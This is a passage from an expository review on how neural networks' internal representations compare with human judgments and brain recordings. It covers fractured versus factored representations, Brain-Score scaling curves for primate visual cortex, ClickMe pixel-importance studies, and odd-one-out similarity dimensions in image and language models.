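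On the Jim Rutt Show, Stanley concedes that the picture networks have only dozens to hundreds of connections, while a language model has billions, and that the evidence about language models is indirect and not proof. He also admits there is no good general measure of how fractured a network is. Some critics think the apparent mess may be a good representation that people fail to understand. Stanley replies that mixing up unrelated things is a poor way to organize anything, and that the damage is visible in the sweeps.

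### Can gradient descent find the orderly version?

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues returned to the same three pictures. When they kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained its other weights, many of the hidden pictures came out symmetric. They also started from a densely connected network and repeatedly removed one of any two units with nearly the same picture, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units looked much more orderly.

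Do and colleagues scored each network by the share of its weights that could change while an AI judge still recognized the picture. Three standard methods of removing weights scored 0 on every picture. Their own method reached 0.18 for the skull, 0.24 for the apple and 0.28 for the butterfly, but only near a particular number of layers, which differed between pictures. The score is crude because it also counts weights that do nothing. Still, the result shows that the network's design affects what gradient descent finds. They also report that fitting three targets in one network destroyed the orderly structure. This is some evidence against the hope that more data will produce order, although three targets are far fewer than thousands of skulls.

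Stanley and Joel Lehman, another of the original four, have since found a way to change the training instead. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second, small network that tries to compress the activity of the first and reconstruct it. The first network then minimizes

task error + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the added pressure. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this pushes the hidden units towards regularity. Trained on the butterfly, the method produced more symmetric units than plain gradient descent, though not from every random starting point, and the butterfly's body came out slightly less accurate.

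The added term rewards regular activity, so more regular activity is not very surprising. The method's success on a task where it could have failed is better evidence. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on half of the 9,312 division problems in arithmetic modulo 97. With weight decay alone, the network typically took 98,000 steps to solve at least 99 percent of the other half. With the best version of the new method, it took 8,000. The original paper had raised the possibility that only a search without a fixed goal could produce good representations, and these results count against that.

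### Whether the difference matters later

Two networks that draw the same skull may respond differently to further training. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) took evolved and conventionally trained networks and trained them further on only part of the picture, such as the region around the mouth. They gradually changed the target from a closed mouth to an open one and back, 30 times, and checked the rest of the face. The evolved skull stayed close to the original. The conventionally trained skull deteriorated progressively, even after they searched for its best network size and training settings.

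The targets came from varying a weight in the evolved network, which might have given that network an unfair advantage, but the weight was not among those that changed most during the new training. The evolved skull network also forgot less than its trained copy on targets made with an image-editing program, including one with a smaller nose, though not all of these targets worked equally well. Both kinds of network forgot badly when the new target was an X painted across one side of the face, so an orderly representation helps only with changes that fit its order.

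Further experiments suggest that the representation causes the difference in forgetting. Adding spare units to the evolved networks made them forget more. Training new networks to match the distances between items inside an evolved network, much as RSA measures them, made them forget less. So checking a model's current outputs can miss a difference that affects its behavior after further training, at least in networks this small.

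### Factored representations from ordinary training

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on the other side in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five hidden processes in parallel and merged the five outputs at each step into a single symbol. They then trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol, without telling it that there were five processes. Tracking one process takes two dimensions of activity, so a representation that keeps the processes separate needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while one that treats every combination of their states as a distinct case needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

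During training, the activity shrank to about 10 dimensions, with a separate set for each process. Larger models, which had room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results. When Shai and colleagues made the processes depend on each other, so that separating them reduced accuracy somewhat, the models still separated them first and only later added dimensions. Training on next-symbol prediction alone can thus favor factoring.

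This shows that gradient descent does not always entangle representations, but Kumar and colleagues did not claim that it does. It does not test for fracture, because a network can keep five processes apart and still compute each of them by a collection of special cases. The 10 dimensions also cover only 95 percent of the variance, so weaker signals may lie outside them. The researchers knew the five processes in advance, but nobody knows the corresponding processes for ordinary text.

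Evidence from full-sized language models is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues accept that the orderly arrangements other researchers have found for days of the week, colors and counting suggest good representations of those topics. They also cite a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 percent less well after prompt changes that did not affect meaning. They suggest that models may represent well-covered topics in a unified way and sparsely covered ones in fragments, but nobody has yet tested this directly. They concede that researchers cannot yet tell a fractured representation from one that is "alien but nevertheless high-quality", so failure to read a network does not show that its representations are bad.

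## Object recognition: behavior keeps converging while the fit to the brain levels off

The picture networks in the last section were tiny, and researchers could compare them only with each other. Networks that recognize objects in photographs come in a wide range of sizes, and neuroscientists have recorded how monkeys' neurons respond to similar images. Researchers can therefore test whether increasing a network's scale makes its mistakes more like people's and whether it makes the network's internal activity better at predicting activity in the visual system. In an experiment with more than 600 networks, the mistakes kept becoming more like people's as scale increased, while the predictions of brain activity improved at first and then leveled off.

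### How Brain-Score compares networks with brains

Primates recognize objects largely through the ventral visual stream, a series of brain areas that runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Later areas respond to more complex features. About a decade ago, neuroscientists found that networks trained only to name objects predicted the activity of IT neurons better than models designed by hand. More accurate networks also made better predictions. This raised the hope that engineers who built better image classifiers would also produce better models of the brain.

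*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) turned the comparison into a public benchmark. Its neural tests use linear predictivity, so a network scores well if weighted sums of its activity predict the recordings. The recordings come from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, in two macaques that saw each of 2,560 images about 50 times.

The behavioral test uses 240 images, each showing an object in a random position and pose against a natural background. In the human experiment, 1,472 people saw an image for a tenth of a second and then chose between two objects, the right one and one of 23 others. To get comparable choices from a network, the researchers train a simple classifier on its activity for 2,160 other images. If the image shows a dog and the alternative is a bear, the network's score is

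p(dog) / (p(dog) + p(bear))

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to each object. The researchers then correct for any tendency to favor certain answers, and subtract the average difficulty of each pair of objects. A network therefore gets no credit for finding dogs harder to tell from bears than from zebras. It has to find the same particular images difficult, and confuse them with the same objects, as people do. The final score is the correlation between the two patterns, corrected for noise in the human data. A network that never made a mistake would not get a perfect score, because people do make mistakes.

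In 2018, Schrimpf and colleagues found that a network's overall score rose with its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The correlation was 0.92 among small networks with randomly combined designs, but it was not significant among leading networks with an accuracy of at least 70 percent. Behavioral scores followed accuracy more reliably than neural alignment did, but the two most accurate networks, NASNet and PNASNet, still scored considerably lower on behavior than the older ResNet-101. Different teams built these networks in different ways, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of scale.

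### Two curves from 600 networks

Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained their own networks from six design families. These included convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and learn how to relate them. Gokce and Schrimpf varied the number of parameters within several families. They also varied the training data, from a single image per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs chosen to reflect the objects that matter to people. They then scored every network on behavior and on its fit to V1, V2, V4 and IT.

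Two curves summarize the results:

behavior: S = 1 − 1.4C^(−0.06)

neural alignment: S = 0.48 − 0.55C^(−0.16)

S is the score, where 1 is the best possible given the noise in the data, and C is the training compute in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations. For a network trained with 10²¹ operations, C is 10⁸, so the behavioral score is 1 − 1.4 × 10^(−0.48), or about 0.54, and the neural score is 0.48 − 0.55 × 10^(−1.28), or about 0.45.

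| Training operations | Behavior | Neural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 10²³ | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.73 | 0.47 |

According to the curves, a tenfold increase in computation closes about 31 percent of the gap between a network's neural score and 0.48, so the neural score soon has little room to improve. The same increase closes only about 13 percent of the gap between the behavioral score and 1, but that gap is much larger.

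The behavioral curve tends towards 1, but that limit probably means only that the behavioral scores showed no sign of leveling off within the range tested. It is weak evidence that sufficiently large networks will make exactly the same mistakes as people. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested, and even a score of 0.9 is far beyond the worked example. It requires C^0.06 to equal 14, which means about 10³² operations, a hundred billion times as many as in that example. The published exponents are also rounded, so if 0.06 stands for anything between 0.055 and 0.065, the requirement could be as low as 4 × 10³⁰ or as high as 7 × 10³³.

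Even other primates do not reach a correlation of 1 with people. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* reports a correlation of 0.77 between macaques and people in which images they found difficult, and 0.73 between marmosets and people. The scoring was somewhat different, so these figures allow only a rough comparison, but they suggest that 0.54 is a substantial resemblance, though still well below a monkey's.

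Gokce and Schrimpf found the same split between the two curves with a different training method, SimCLR, which learns from unlabeled images by matching altered versions of the same picture. They also tested 94 networks trained by other teams, including CLIP and DINOv2, which had learned from much larger and more varied datasets. Extensive training improved the behavioral scores of such networks, but their neural scores stayed at about the same plateau.

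Some of the neural score does not come from learning. Convolutional networks with random weights already predicted brain activity to some extent, although their behavioral scores were close to zero. Training raised the scores more for IT than for V1 and V2. Since the neural curve combines all four areas, it is probably flatter than a curve for IT alone would be. The plateau shows only that more of the same training eventually stops helping, not that learning contributes nothing to neural alignment.

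The behavioral score also depends partly on the network's internal activity. A network trained on ImageNet isn't trained to choose between a dog and a bear in these images, so the researchers fitted a classifier to its activity and scored the classifier's choices. Like the fitted similarity judgments in Avitan and Golan's study, this can bring out information that the network has but would not use in the same way by itself. A rising score therefore means that the network's activity increasingly supports human-like choices, but it may be weaker evidence of what the network would do with its own output layer.

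The gap may also reflect a difference between species, because the neural recordings came from macaques and the behavioral data in Brain-Score came from people. *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, a commentary on experiments by Zhang and colleagues, reports that monkeys' behavior most resembled that of networks trained on images alone, while people's behavior was closer to that of networks trained to connect images with language. A network could become more like a person without becoming more like a monkey. Its behavioral score would then keep rising while its neural score leveled off, even if it represented objects just as people do. Recordings from human brains are needed to test this explanation.

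### The plateau in eight sets of recordings

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the neural comparison to eight datasets. Three contain electrode recordings from macaques. The other five come from people, two using fMRI (which measures changes in blood flow in the brain) and three using EEG or MEG (which measure electric or magnetic fields outside the head). The researchers fitted curves to the scores of the controlled networks, then checked the curves against 12 larger networks from other teams, some trained on more than two billion images. Neural alignment rose and then leveled off in every dataset, and the larger networks followed the curves.

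The fit to human recordings also levels off, so the difference between species cannot be the only cause of the plateau. But the study did not repeat the behavioral test, so the direct evidence that models' behavior keeps becoming more human-like after their fit to the brain stops improving comes from the 2025 experiment.

The two studies also count computation differently. The later one multiplies the number of training images by the operations needed to process one image once, which leaves out repeated passes over the images and the computation used to adjust the weights. The largest network in the controlled experiment used about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations by this count. Including a few hundred passes and the weight adjustments raises the total to something like 10²⁰, so the 10²¹ in the worked example is probably near or beyond the upper end of the experiment's range. The figures for 10²³ and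 10²⁵ are certainly extrapolations.

The plateau's height varies widely between datasets. For six of them, Gokce and colleagues report how well a linear mapping performed when they fitted it to all the available images.

| Recordings | Images for fitting the mapping | Average noise ceiling | Linear mapping score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque electrodes (TVSD) | 22,248 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Human fMRI (NSD) | about 9,000 per person | 0.55 | 0.69 |
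| Human fMRI (THINGS) | 8,640 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Human MEG (THINGS) | 22,248 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Human EEG (THINGS-EEG2) | 16,540 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Human EEG (THINGS-EEG1) | 22,248 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The scores already account for the noise ceiling, an estimate of how well any model could predict the recordings, but they still differ by a factor of three. Some of the difference may come from errors in estimating the ceilings, which matter most where a ceiling is low. The correction removes only the variation in responses between showings of the same image. If neurons respond consistently to something that plays no part in recognizing objects, a network that doesn't capture it will score lower.

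The number of images used to fit the mapping has an even larger effect. With only a few hundred images, researchers will get many of the thousands of coefficients wrong, so even a network that has all the information needed to predict a neuron will score badly. When Gokce and colleagues used more images, the scores rose steadily, and this helped more than anything else they tried. For four of the datasets, the fitted curves tend towards a perfect score, while those for TVSD and NSD level off around 0.9 and 0.8. These are also extrapolations, but they show why it would be a mistake to read 0.48 as the share of the brain's visual representations that networks have learned.

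The plateau itself is harder to explain by a shortage of images. The researchers compare small and large networks using the same images, and the fit to the brain stops improving as the networks get larger. The shortage could still contribute if it hurts large networks more, since they have more activity to fit. But RSA, which needs no fitted coefficients, showed the same general pattern, although less clearly.

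The linearity of the mapping also matters. As the examples with linear networks showed, linear predictivity ignores any stretching or rotation of a hidden layer, so holding the right features in different proportions or mixtures does not lower a large network's score, though needing more than a weighted sum to recover them can. Gokce and colleagues tried a more flexible mapping that learns which parts of the image to attend to and shares what it learns between subjects, but the average score for the six datasets rose only from 0.516 to 0.527. The restriction to linear mappings therefore does not seem to explain most of the gap. All these scores measure how well a network predicts a brain, and predicting the network's units from brain activity is a separate test.

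### Evidence of a decline

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that more accurate networks predicted IT activity less well, a decline rather than a plateau. They saw this among 104 networks on three sets of Brain-Score recordings, then tested 135 networks on a different kind of recording. For these recordings, each of two monkeys saw 14 photographs. The experimenters shifted each photograph across a grid of positions so that the same neurons responded to one part of it after another. This produced a map of the parts the neurons responded to most.

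The neurons responded strongly to faces, to some other objects, and to things that usually accompany faces. In a very accurate network, the units that best matched the neurons responded strongly to the background instead. A network with 84.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses no better than one with 74.3 percent.

Fourteen photographs per monkey is a small sample, even though shifting them produced thousands of measurements. Linsley and colleagues reduced the risk of overfitting by always testing the mapping on a photograph they had not used to fit it. They also chose neurons from areas that respond to faces, and ImageNet has no category for faces. They acknowledge that this could bias the results, but point out that the Brain-Score recordings, which do not have this limitation, show the same trend.

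*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that networks in the Brain-Score data predicted IT activity better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70 percent, then worse as it rose further. The researchers also tested hundreds of networks from a public library that implements its models in a standard way, and compared their accuracy on a corrected version of ImageNet with a baseline from five people. About 30 percent of the networks were as accurate as people, and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT activity about as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019.

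### Leveling off or getting worse

Linsley, Feng and Serre found a decline using Brain-Score data that include the same IT recordings Gokce and Schrimpf used, so different recordings cannot fully explain the disagreement. However, the groups studied different networks and summarized them in different ways.

Gokce and Schrimpf trained networks for their study, plotted alignment against computation, and fitted a curve of the form E − AC^(−α). This curve can rise towards a limit but cannot rise and then fall, so a mild decline among the largest networks would appear as a plateau in the fit.

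Linsley and colleagues plotted neural alignment against accuracy for networks that other people had built. They concentrated on the frontier, the networks that come closest to doing well on both. Strictly defined, a frontier contains every network that no other network beats on both measures. It can only slope downwards, because a network is no longer on the frontier if a more accurate one also has better alignment. A downward slope therefore shows that the most accurate network is not the most brain-like one, which is a weaker claim than that accuracy makes networks less brain-like.

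Comparing only the best networks at each level of accuracy can also make neural scores appear to decline when fewer networks reach high accuracy. Suppose that neural scores are spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.50 at every level of accuracy, so the typical score never changes. The best of 200 moderately accurate networks will still score almost exactly 0.50 on average, while the best of four extremely accurate ones will score about 0.48.

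Linsley, Feng and Serre's analysis of the networks gives some support for a plateau. Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy and more training data had better neural alignment. Among the more accurate ones, nothing about their design, including the number of parameters, number of layers and training data, explained the differences in alignment. If increasing scale reduced alignment, one would expect the number of parameters to matter in this group. But the group may have been too uniform to reveal an effect.

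Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf found that neural alignment still rose with accuracy among their more accurate networks, with correlations of 0.67 for those trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for those trained on EcoSet. But this group included every network with an accuracy of at least 40 percent. Many of these fall below the 70 percent at which Linsley and colleagues see the trend turn, so the correlations do not show whether alignment keeps rising above that point.

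The evidence for leveling off is stronger than the evidence for a decline, because it comes from controlled training and holds across several kinds of brain recording. Fit to the brain may still decline among the most accurate networks. Either way, networks have kept improving at naming objects without becoming noticeably better at predicting brain activity, contrary to the early hope that the two would improve together.

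### The same mistakes for different reasons

The two groups agree more about networks' errors than about how well networks match the brain. Linsley and colleagues accept that networks' patterns of error have come to resemble people's, and not simply because networks make fewer mistakes. But they argue that networks and people recognize objects in increasingly different ways. Their evidence comes from studying which parts of a photograph each relies on to recognize an object.

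Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used data from an online game called ClickMe. A player sees a photograph and marks the parts that seem important for recognizing the object. The game copies these parts onto a blank canvas, and a neural network has to name the object from them as quickly as possible. Combining many players' clicks gives a map of each pixel's importance, measured as the probability that someone marked it. The game produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs. People mostly marked animals' faces and the parts of objects that show their use, such as a shovel's blade.

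For each network, the researchers mapped how much its answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. They correlated this map with the human map and divided by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two randomly chosen halves of the players. The best of 84 networks, DenseNet121, reached only 38 percent of the human level of agreement. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt that named 85.8 percent of the photographs correctly, reached 22 percent of the human level, about the same as a network that named only 63 percent correctly.

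These maps do not show how a network represents anything internally. Two networks that give the same output for every possible image also respond in the same way to a small change in any pixel, whatever their hidden layers look like. Agreement with ClickMe is therefore a form of behavioral similarity, and it can move in the opposite direction from agreement in errors because the two tests measure different things. For example, a person might recognize wolves by their muzzles, and a network might recognize them by the snow around them. Both will correctly name a wolf standing in snow, and both may fail if it is too dark to make out either muzzle or snow. Their errors on such photographs would match even though they relied on different pixels. The difference would show up in a photograph of a wolf on a beach, where the muzzle is visible but there is no snow.

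This kind of difference is difficult to detect with Brain-Score's behavioral test, because its images place objects against randomized backgrounds and the classifier that produces the network's choices learns from images of the same type. A network that relies on backgrounds in ordinary photographs would gain little from them here. Backgrounds are useful in ImageNet photographs, and Linsley and colleagues show examples in which a vision transformer relied on backgrounds and even watermarks. So as networks improve, they may confuse the same objects as people do on Brain-Score while relying more on backgrounds in ImageNet.

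The pixel maps are fairly crude evidence. People report what they believe is important, which may not be what their visual system uses, and a network's response to tiny changes in a pixel may not show what it would do if a whole region were missing. Many players also marked the middle of the photograph, and a single average map, applied to every photograph, agreed with people better than half of the networks did. The measured agreement also depends on the calculation. The 2025 study smoothed the networks' maps, and its best network accounted for about 50 percent of the variance in the human maps. However, the decline beyond the best network appeared in both studies.

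Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not depend on what people said was important. They showed 199 people photographs of animals and other things, revealing between 1 and 100 percent of the important pixels, and gave them about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. They compared how people's and networks' decisions depended on how much was visible. More accurate networks again tended to be less like people. This makes it less likely that the decline is just a side effect of the clicking game, although sorting animals from other things is much simpler than naming a thousand kinds of object.

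Changing how the networks are trained can reduce the divergence, so their basic design does not seem to be the cause. When Linsley and colleagues trained six existing designs both to name objects and to match the ClickMe maps, the resulting networks predicted IT activity better than any of the 135 others, though they still explained only 50 to 60 percent of the variance in the neurons' activity. Ordinary training on labeled photographs does not push a network to rely on a muzzle rather than the snow around it, as long as both lead to the right name.

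## Judgments of which objects are alike

The question of whether a strawberry is more like a lemon or a fire engine has no correct answer, so two systems can't agree on it simply because both are right. Researchers can use millions of such judgments to calculate a few dozen dimensions that people can name, such as "food-related" or "red". They have done this for people, image networks and language models, and many of the dimensions look alike, but it is less certain that the models use them.

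### From choices to dimensions

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. This avoids rating scales, which people use in different ways. The largest set of answers uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 objects. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu et al., 2024) reports 4,699,160 valid answers in this set, from 12,340 people. That is about 0.44 percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, so researchers need a model of people's choices to predict the rest.

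The usual model gives each object a list of weights, one for each dimension and none of them negative. The similarity of objects i and j is x_i·x_j, which means multiplying their weights on each dimension and adding up the products. The probability that someone picks k as the odd one out is

p(k) = exp(x_i·x_j) / [exp(x_i·x_j) + exp(x_i·x_k) + exp(x_j·x_k)]

Suppose there are only three dimensions, with these invented weights:

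| | Food | Red | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Lemon | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The similarity is 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1 for strawberry and lemon, 1.0 × 1.2 = 1.2 for strawberry and fire engine, and 0 for lemon and fire engine. Their exponentials are about 8.17, 3.32 and 1, which sum to 12.49. The fire engine is therefore the odd one out with probability 8.17 / 12.49, or about 0.65. The probability is about 0.27 for the lemon and 0.08 for the strawberry.

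The program starts with 100 dimensions that have no assigned meaning and gives each object random weights on them. It then adjusts the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on the sum of the weights that pushes many of them to zero. Finally, it drops any dimension on which every object has a weight below 0.1, which leaves 66 dimensions for the human data. Researchers name each dimension by looking at the objects with the largest weights, which gives labels like "animal-related", "fluid-related", "tubular" and "disgusting". The 66 dimensions predict 64.1 percent of choices that the program was not trained on. Guessing would get 33.3 percent right, and no model could get much more than 67 percent, because people often disagree about the same triplet.

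The choices alone do not determine these dimensions. The formula depends only on the products x_i·x_j, and rotating all the objects' lists together leaves every product unchanged, just as rotating a hidden layer left distances unchanged in the linear networks. Requiring nonnegative weights and favoring zeros rules out most of these rotations, so the method of analysis contributes to the readability. But when Du and colleagues applied the method to random representations, they could not interpret the resulting dimensions, so the method alone does not produce readability.

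### People and an image network

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, tested VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, on the same task. The network cannot answer questions, so they calculated its choices from the 4,096 units in its next-to-last layer. For each pair of images in a triplet, they multiplied the two sets of activations unit by unit and added up the products. The pair with the largest total counted as the most alike. These choices reflect the layer's geometry more than the network's behavior.

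They generated 20 million choices from 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. They extracted the dimensions from these choices and from people's using the method of *VICE* (2022), which is related to the one above but also estimates how certain each weight is. This produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

Two raters classified each dimension as visual, semantic (concerning what an object is or is for), mixed or unclear, without knowing which system it came from. They rated only 5 of the human dimensions and 6 of the network's as unclear. They also judged whether each dimension stood for a recognizable concept. The dimensions that failed this test accounted for 3.8 percent of the variance in the human weights and 8.0 percent in the network's. The network's dimensions were therefore somewhat less readable than the human ones, but most could plausibly be named.

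The two lists differed more in their balance of semantic and visual dimensions. Semantic dimensions, such as "food-related" and "technology-related", dominated the human list. The network had a larger share of visual dimensions, such as "round", "green" and "stringy", and of dimensions that mixed the two, such as "green and organic". Mahner and colleagues found the same tendency in four other networks, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from images paired with text.

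Even dimensions with the same name often differed in meaning. Pairs of human and network dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but most matched less well. On the network's animal dimension, some pictures of animals had very low weights, while cages and mesh had high ones. Someone who knew only the label "animal-related" would wrongly predict a low weight for a cage. So a name that fits the top few images is weaker evidence than it seems that people can read the dimension.

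To find out which dimension mattered most for a choice, Mahner and colleagues deleted each dimension in turn and recalculated the probabilities. In the worked example, deleting "food" lowers the fire engine's probability from 0.65 to 0.19, whereas deleting "red" raises it to 0.80, so "food" matters most. They did this for 10 million triplets. In a sizable share, people and the network made the same choice, but different dimensions mattered most.

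For instance, renaming the "food" column to "round" would not change any probability in the example. Only other triplets, such as a lemon, a tennis ball and a slice of bread, would show which property mattered.

The difference between VGG-16 and people may have little to do with how people see. People who compare objects at leisure can consider what the objects are for, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may use more visual information when they recognize an object quickly. Their results show that VGG-16 is a poor model of human similarity judgments, but it could be a better model of the first moments of seeing.

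### Language models lean the other way

Du and colleagues gave the task to two language models that could answer it directly. ChatGPT-3.5 received the names and short descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. Each answered about 4.7 million triplets, matching the human trials. They kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the number for people, and considered 60 of ChatGPT's dimensions easy to interpret, 57 of Gemini's and 62 of people's.

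Here the human dimensions were more visual than the models'. They included "red", "white" and "black", which had no counterpart in either model, although Gemini had some dimensions for shape and texture. The models made finer distinctions between kinds of things, with dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock. Both studies used the same human judgments, which look semantic compared with an image network's and visual compared with a language model's.

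Some of the difference arises because the researchers gave ChatGPT dictionary-style descriptions, which may not mention, for example, that a fire engine is red. The model agreed better with people when they used descriptions of the particular photographs instead. Both models are also several generations old.

31 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated with a human dimension above 0.4. The overlap is substantial, but a correlation of 0.4 leaves 84 percent of the variance unexplained. Du and colleagues also found that 3 to 8 dimensions per object preserved nearly all of the predictive accuracy for ChatGPT, compared with 7 to 13 for people. So people seem to draw on more properties of each object, even where the labels match.

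### Size matters less than other properties

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues asked which properties of a language model predict agreement with people. They tested 77 models with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 THINGS objects, saying which of two objects was more similar to a third. The researchers turned each model's answers into a 30-dimensional map of the objects, then rotated, shifted and rescaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible. They measured how much of the variance in the human map the fitted map explained.

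On its own, the number of parameters correlated with agreement at 0.45. But large models differ from small ones in other ways, so the researchers also put all the properties into one regression. Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.13. The width of the layers and the length of text a model can handle had coefficients between 0.04 and 0.05. The number of parameters was not a significant predictor once these were accounted for.

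Size may still matter, because widening a model's layers also adds parameters, so part of the effect attributed to width in the regression may come from size. The study is also correlational, as Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge. Still, GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than some open models with much lower benchmark scores did. FastText, a far smaller system that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers, did notably well, so much of the structure in human similarity judgments may be available from fairly simple statistics of text.

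Instruction tuning might make a model better at answering the question without changing how it represents the objects. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) checked for this by testing each model in two ways on 2,539 word triplets. They asked the model which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and they also calculated an answer from the distances between the words in its internal activity. The table shows how often several instruction-tuned models agreed with the majority of people. Random guessing would match the majority half the time, and individual people matched it 82 percent of the time.

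| Model | Parameters | Internal distances | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 billion | 80% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | 80% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 81% | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 79% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 82% | 82% |

The internal figures are biased somewhat upward because they come from whichever layer agreed best with people. But they hardly change with model size, while the direct answers improve greatly. Scale seems to have made these models' behavior more human-like by improving their use of a similarity structure that small models already had. Instruction tuning changed the internal distances in some families, raising agreement from 66 to 80 percent in the smallest Qwen model, but it made little difference in the Llama models.

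How researchers ask a model also affects how human-like its answers are. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 453,642 THINGS triplets to three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images. Letting the model reason in writing before answering made far more difference than making it larger. When they had to answer immediately, the version with 4 billion parameters agreed with people 41 percent of the time and the version with 30 billion 37 percent. When they could reason first, they agreed 53 and 55 percent of the time.

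### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

The image network that best predicts human judgments after fitting may not be the most human-like. In the earlier example from Avitan and Golan, one network generated a set of artificial judgments, but another often predicted them better. How often this happened depended on the amount of data and the flexibility of the fit.

Their choice formula resembles the one above, but it starts with a network's own activations. If X is the table of activations for all the images, the table of similarities between the images is

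S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ

where ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns, and W is a matrix that the researchers fit to the judgments. For a layer with 1,000 units, W contains a million adjustable numbers. Avitan and Golan adjusted the randomness of the 20 fitted networks' choices so that the best possible guess would be right 67.8 percent of the time, as it is for people.

In each simulation, all 20 networks, including the one that had generated the judgments (the generator), learned a new W and then predicted judgments about images left out of the fitting. For each amount of data, there were 600 simulations, 30 with each network as the generator. The recovery rate is the share of simulations in which the generator predicted best, which would be 5 percent by guessing.

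| Judgments available for fitting | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| A few thousand | below 20% |
| 100,000 | below 50% |
| 4.2 million | below 80% |

The mistakes were systematic, with one version of CLIP often selected when another network had produced the data. Reducing every network to 500 features, so that all had equally large matrices, did not help. With ten more candidate networks, recovery of the correct one leveled off at about 70 percent. Even the general kind of training (on labels, on unlabeled images or on images with text) matched between the selected network and the true one in only 73.7 percent of cases.

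Avitan and Golan compared four ways of using a network's activations to predict human choices, which were leaving them unchanged, giving each unit its own weight, mixing all the units into ten new features, and fitting the full matrix. Each increase in flexibility improved the average prediction of real human choices, but greater flexibility also made it harder to identify the true network. With the full matrix, several networks came close to the best possible score on the human data, and none was significantly better than the rest.

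All 20 networks had already been fitted to the same human data, which made them more alike and harder to tell apart. This did not make the test unfair, because researchers face the same difficulty when several fitted networks predict people well. In one respect the test was too easy, because the true network was always among the candidates, whereas the human representation never is in a real comparison.

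The result undermines the claim that good predictions of people's choices after fitting show that a network represents objects as people do. It doesn't directly undermine the work of Mahner or Du and their colleagues, who extracted dimensions from each system's own choices without adjusting the system to resemble people. It also doesn't directly apply to Studdiford and colleagues, who allowed only rotation, shifting and rescaling. Avitan and Golan recommend testing candidate models on images about which they disagree, just as the lemon, tennis ball and bread would distinguish choices based on "food" from choices based on "round".

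### Whether a model uses the dimensions

Dimensions calculated from a model's choices summarize those choices, but the model may have made them in some other way. Du and colleagues could not examine the internal representations of ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini, which were closed to outside researchers, but they did compare answers with internal distances in two open models. Similarities based on the answers correlated with those based on internal distances at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and only 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's answers matched people's similarity judgments well (0.70), but its internal distances matched them much less closely (0.42). Those distances came from the part of the model that processes images, so they may have missed human-like structure that appears later. Even so, it would be unsafe to infer a model's internal representations from its answers.

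If the dimensions were a stable part of a model, different tasks should also reveal the same structure. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared triplet judgments with lists of features for the same 30 items. The two tasks revealed similar structures in people but not in the language models of the time. Newer models may be more consistent.

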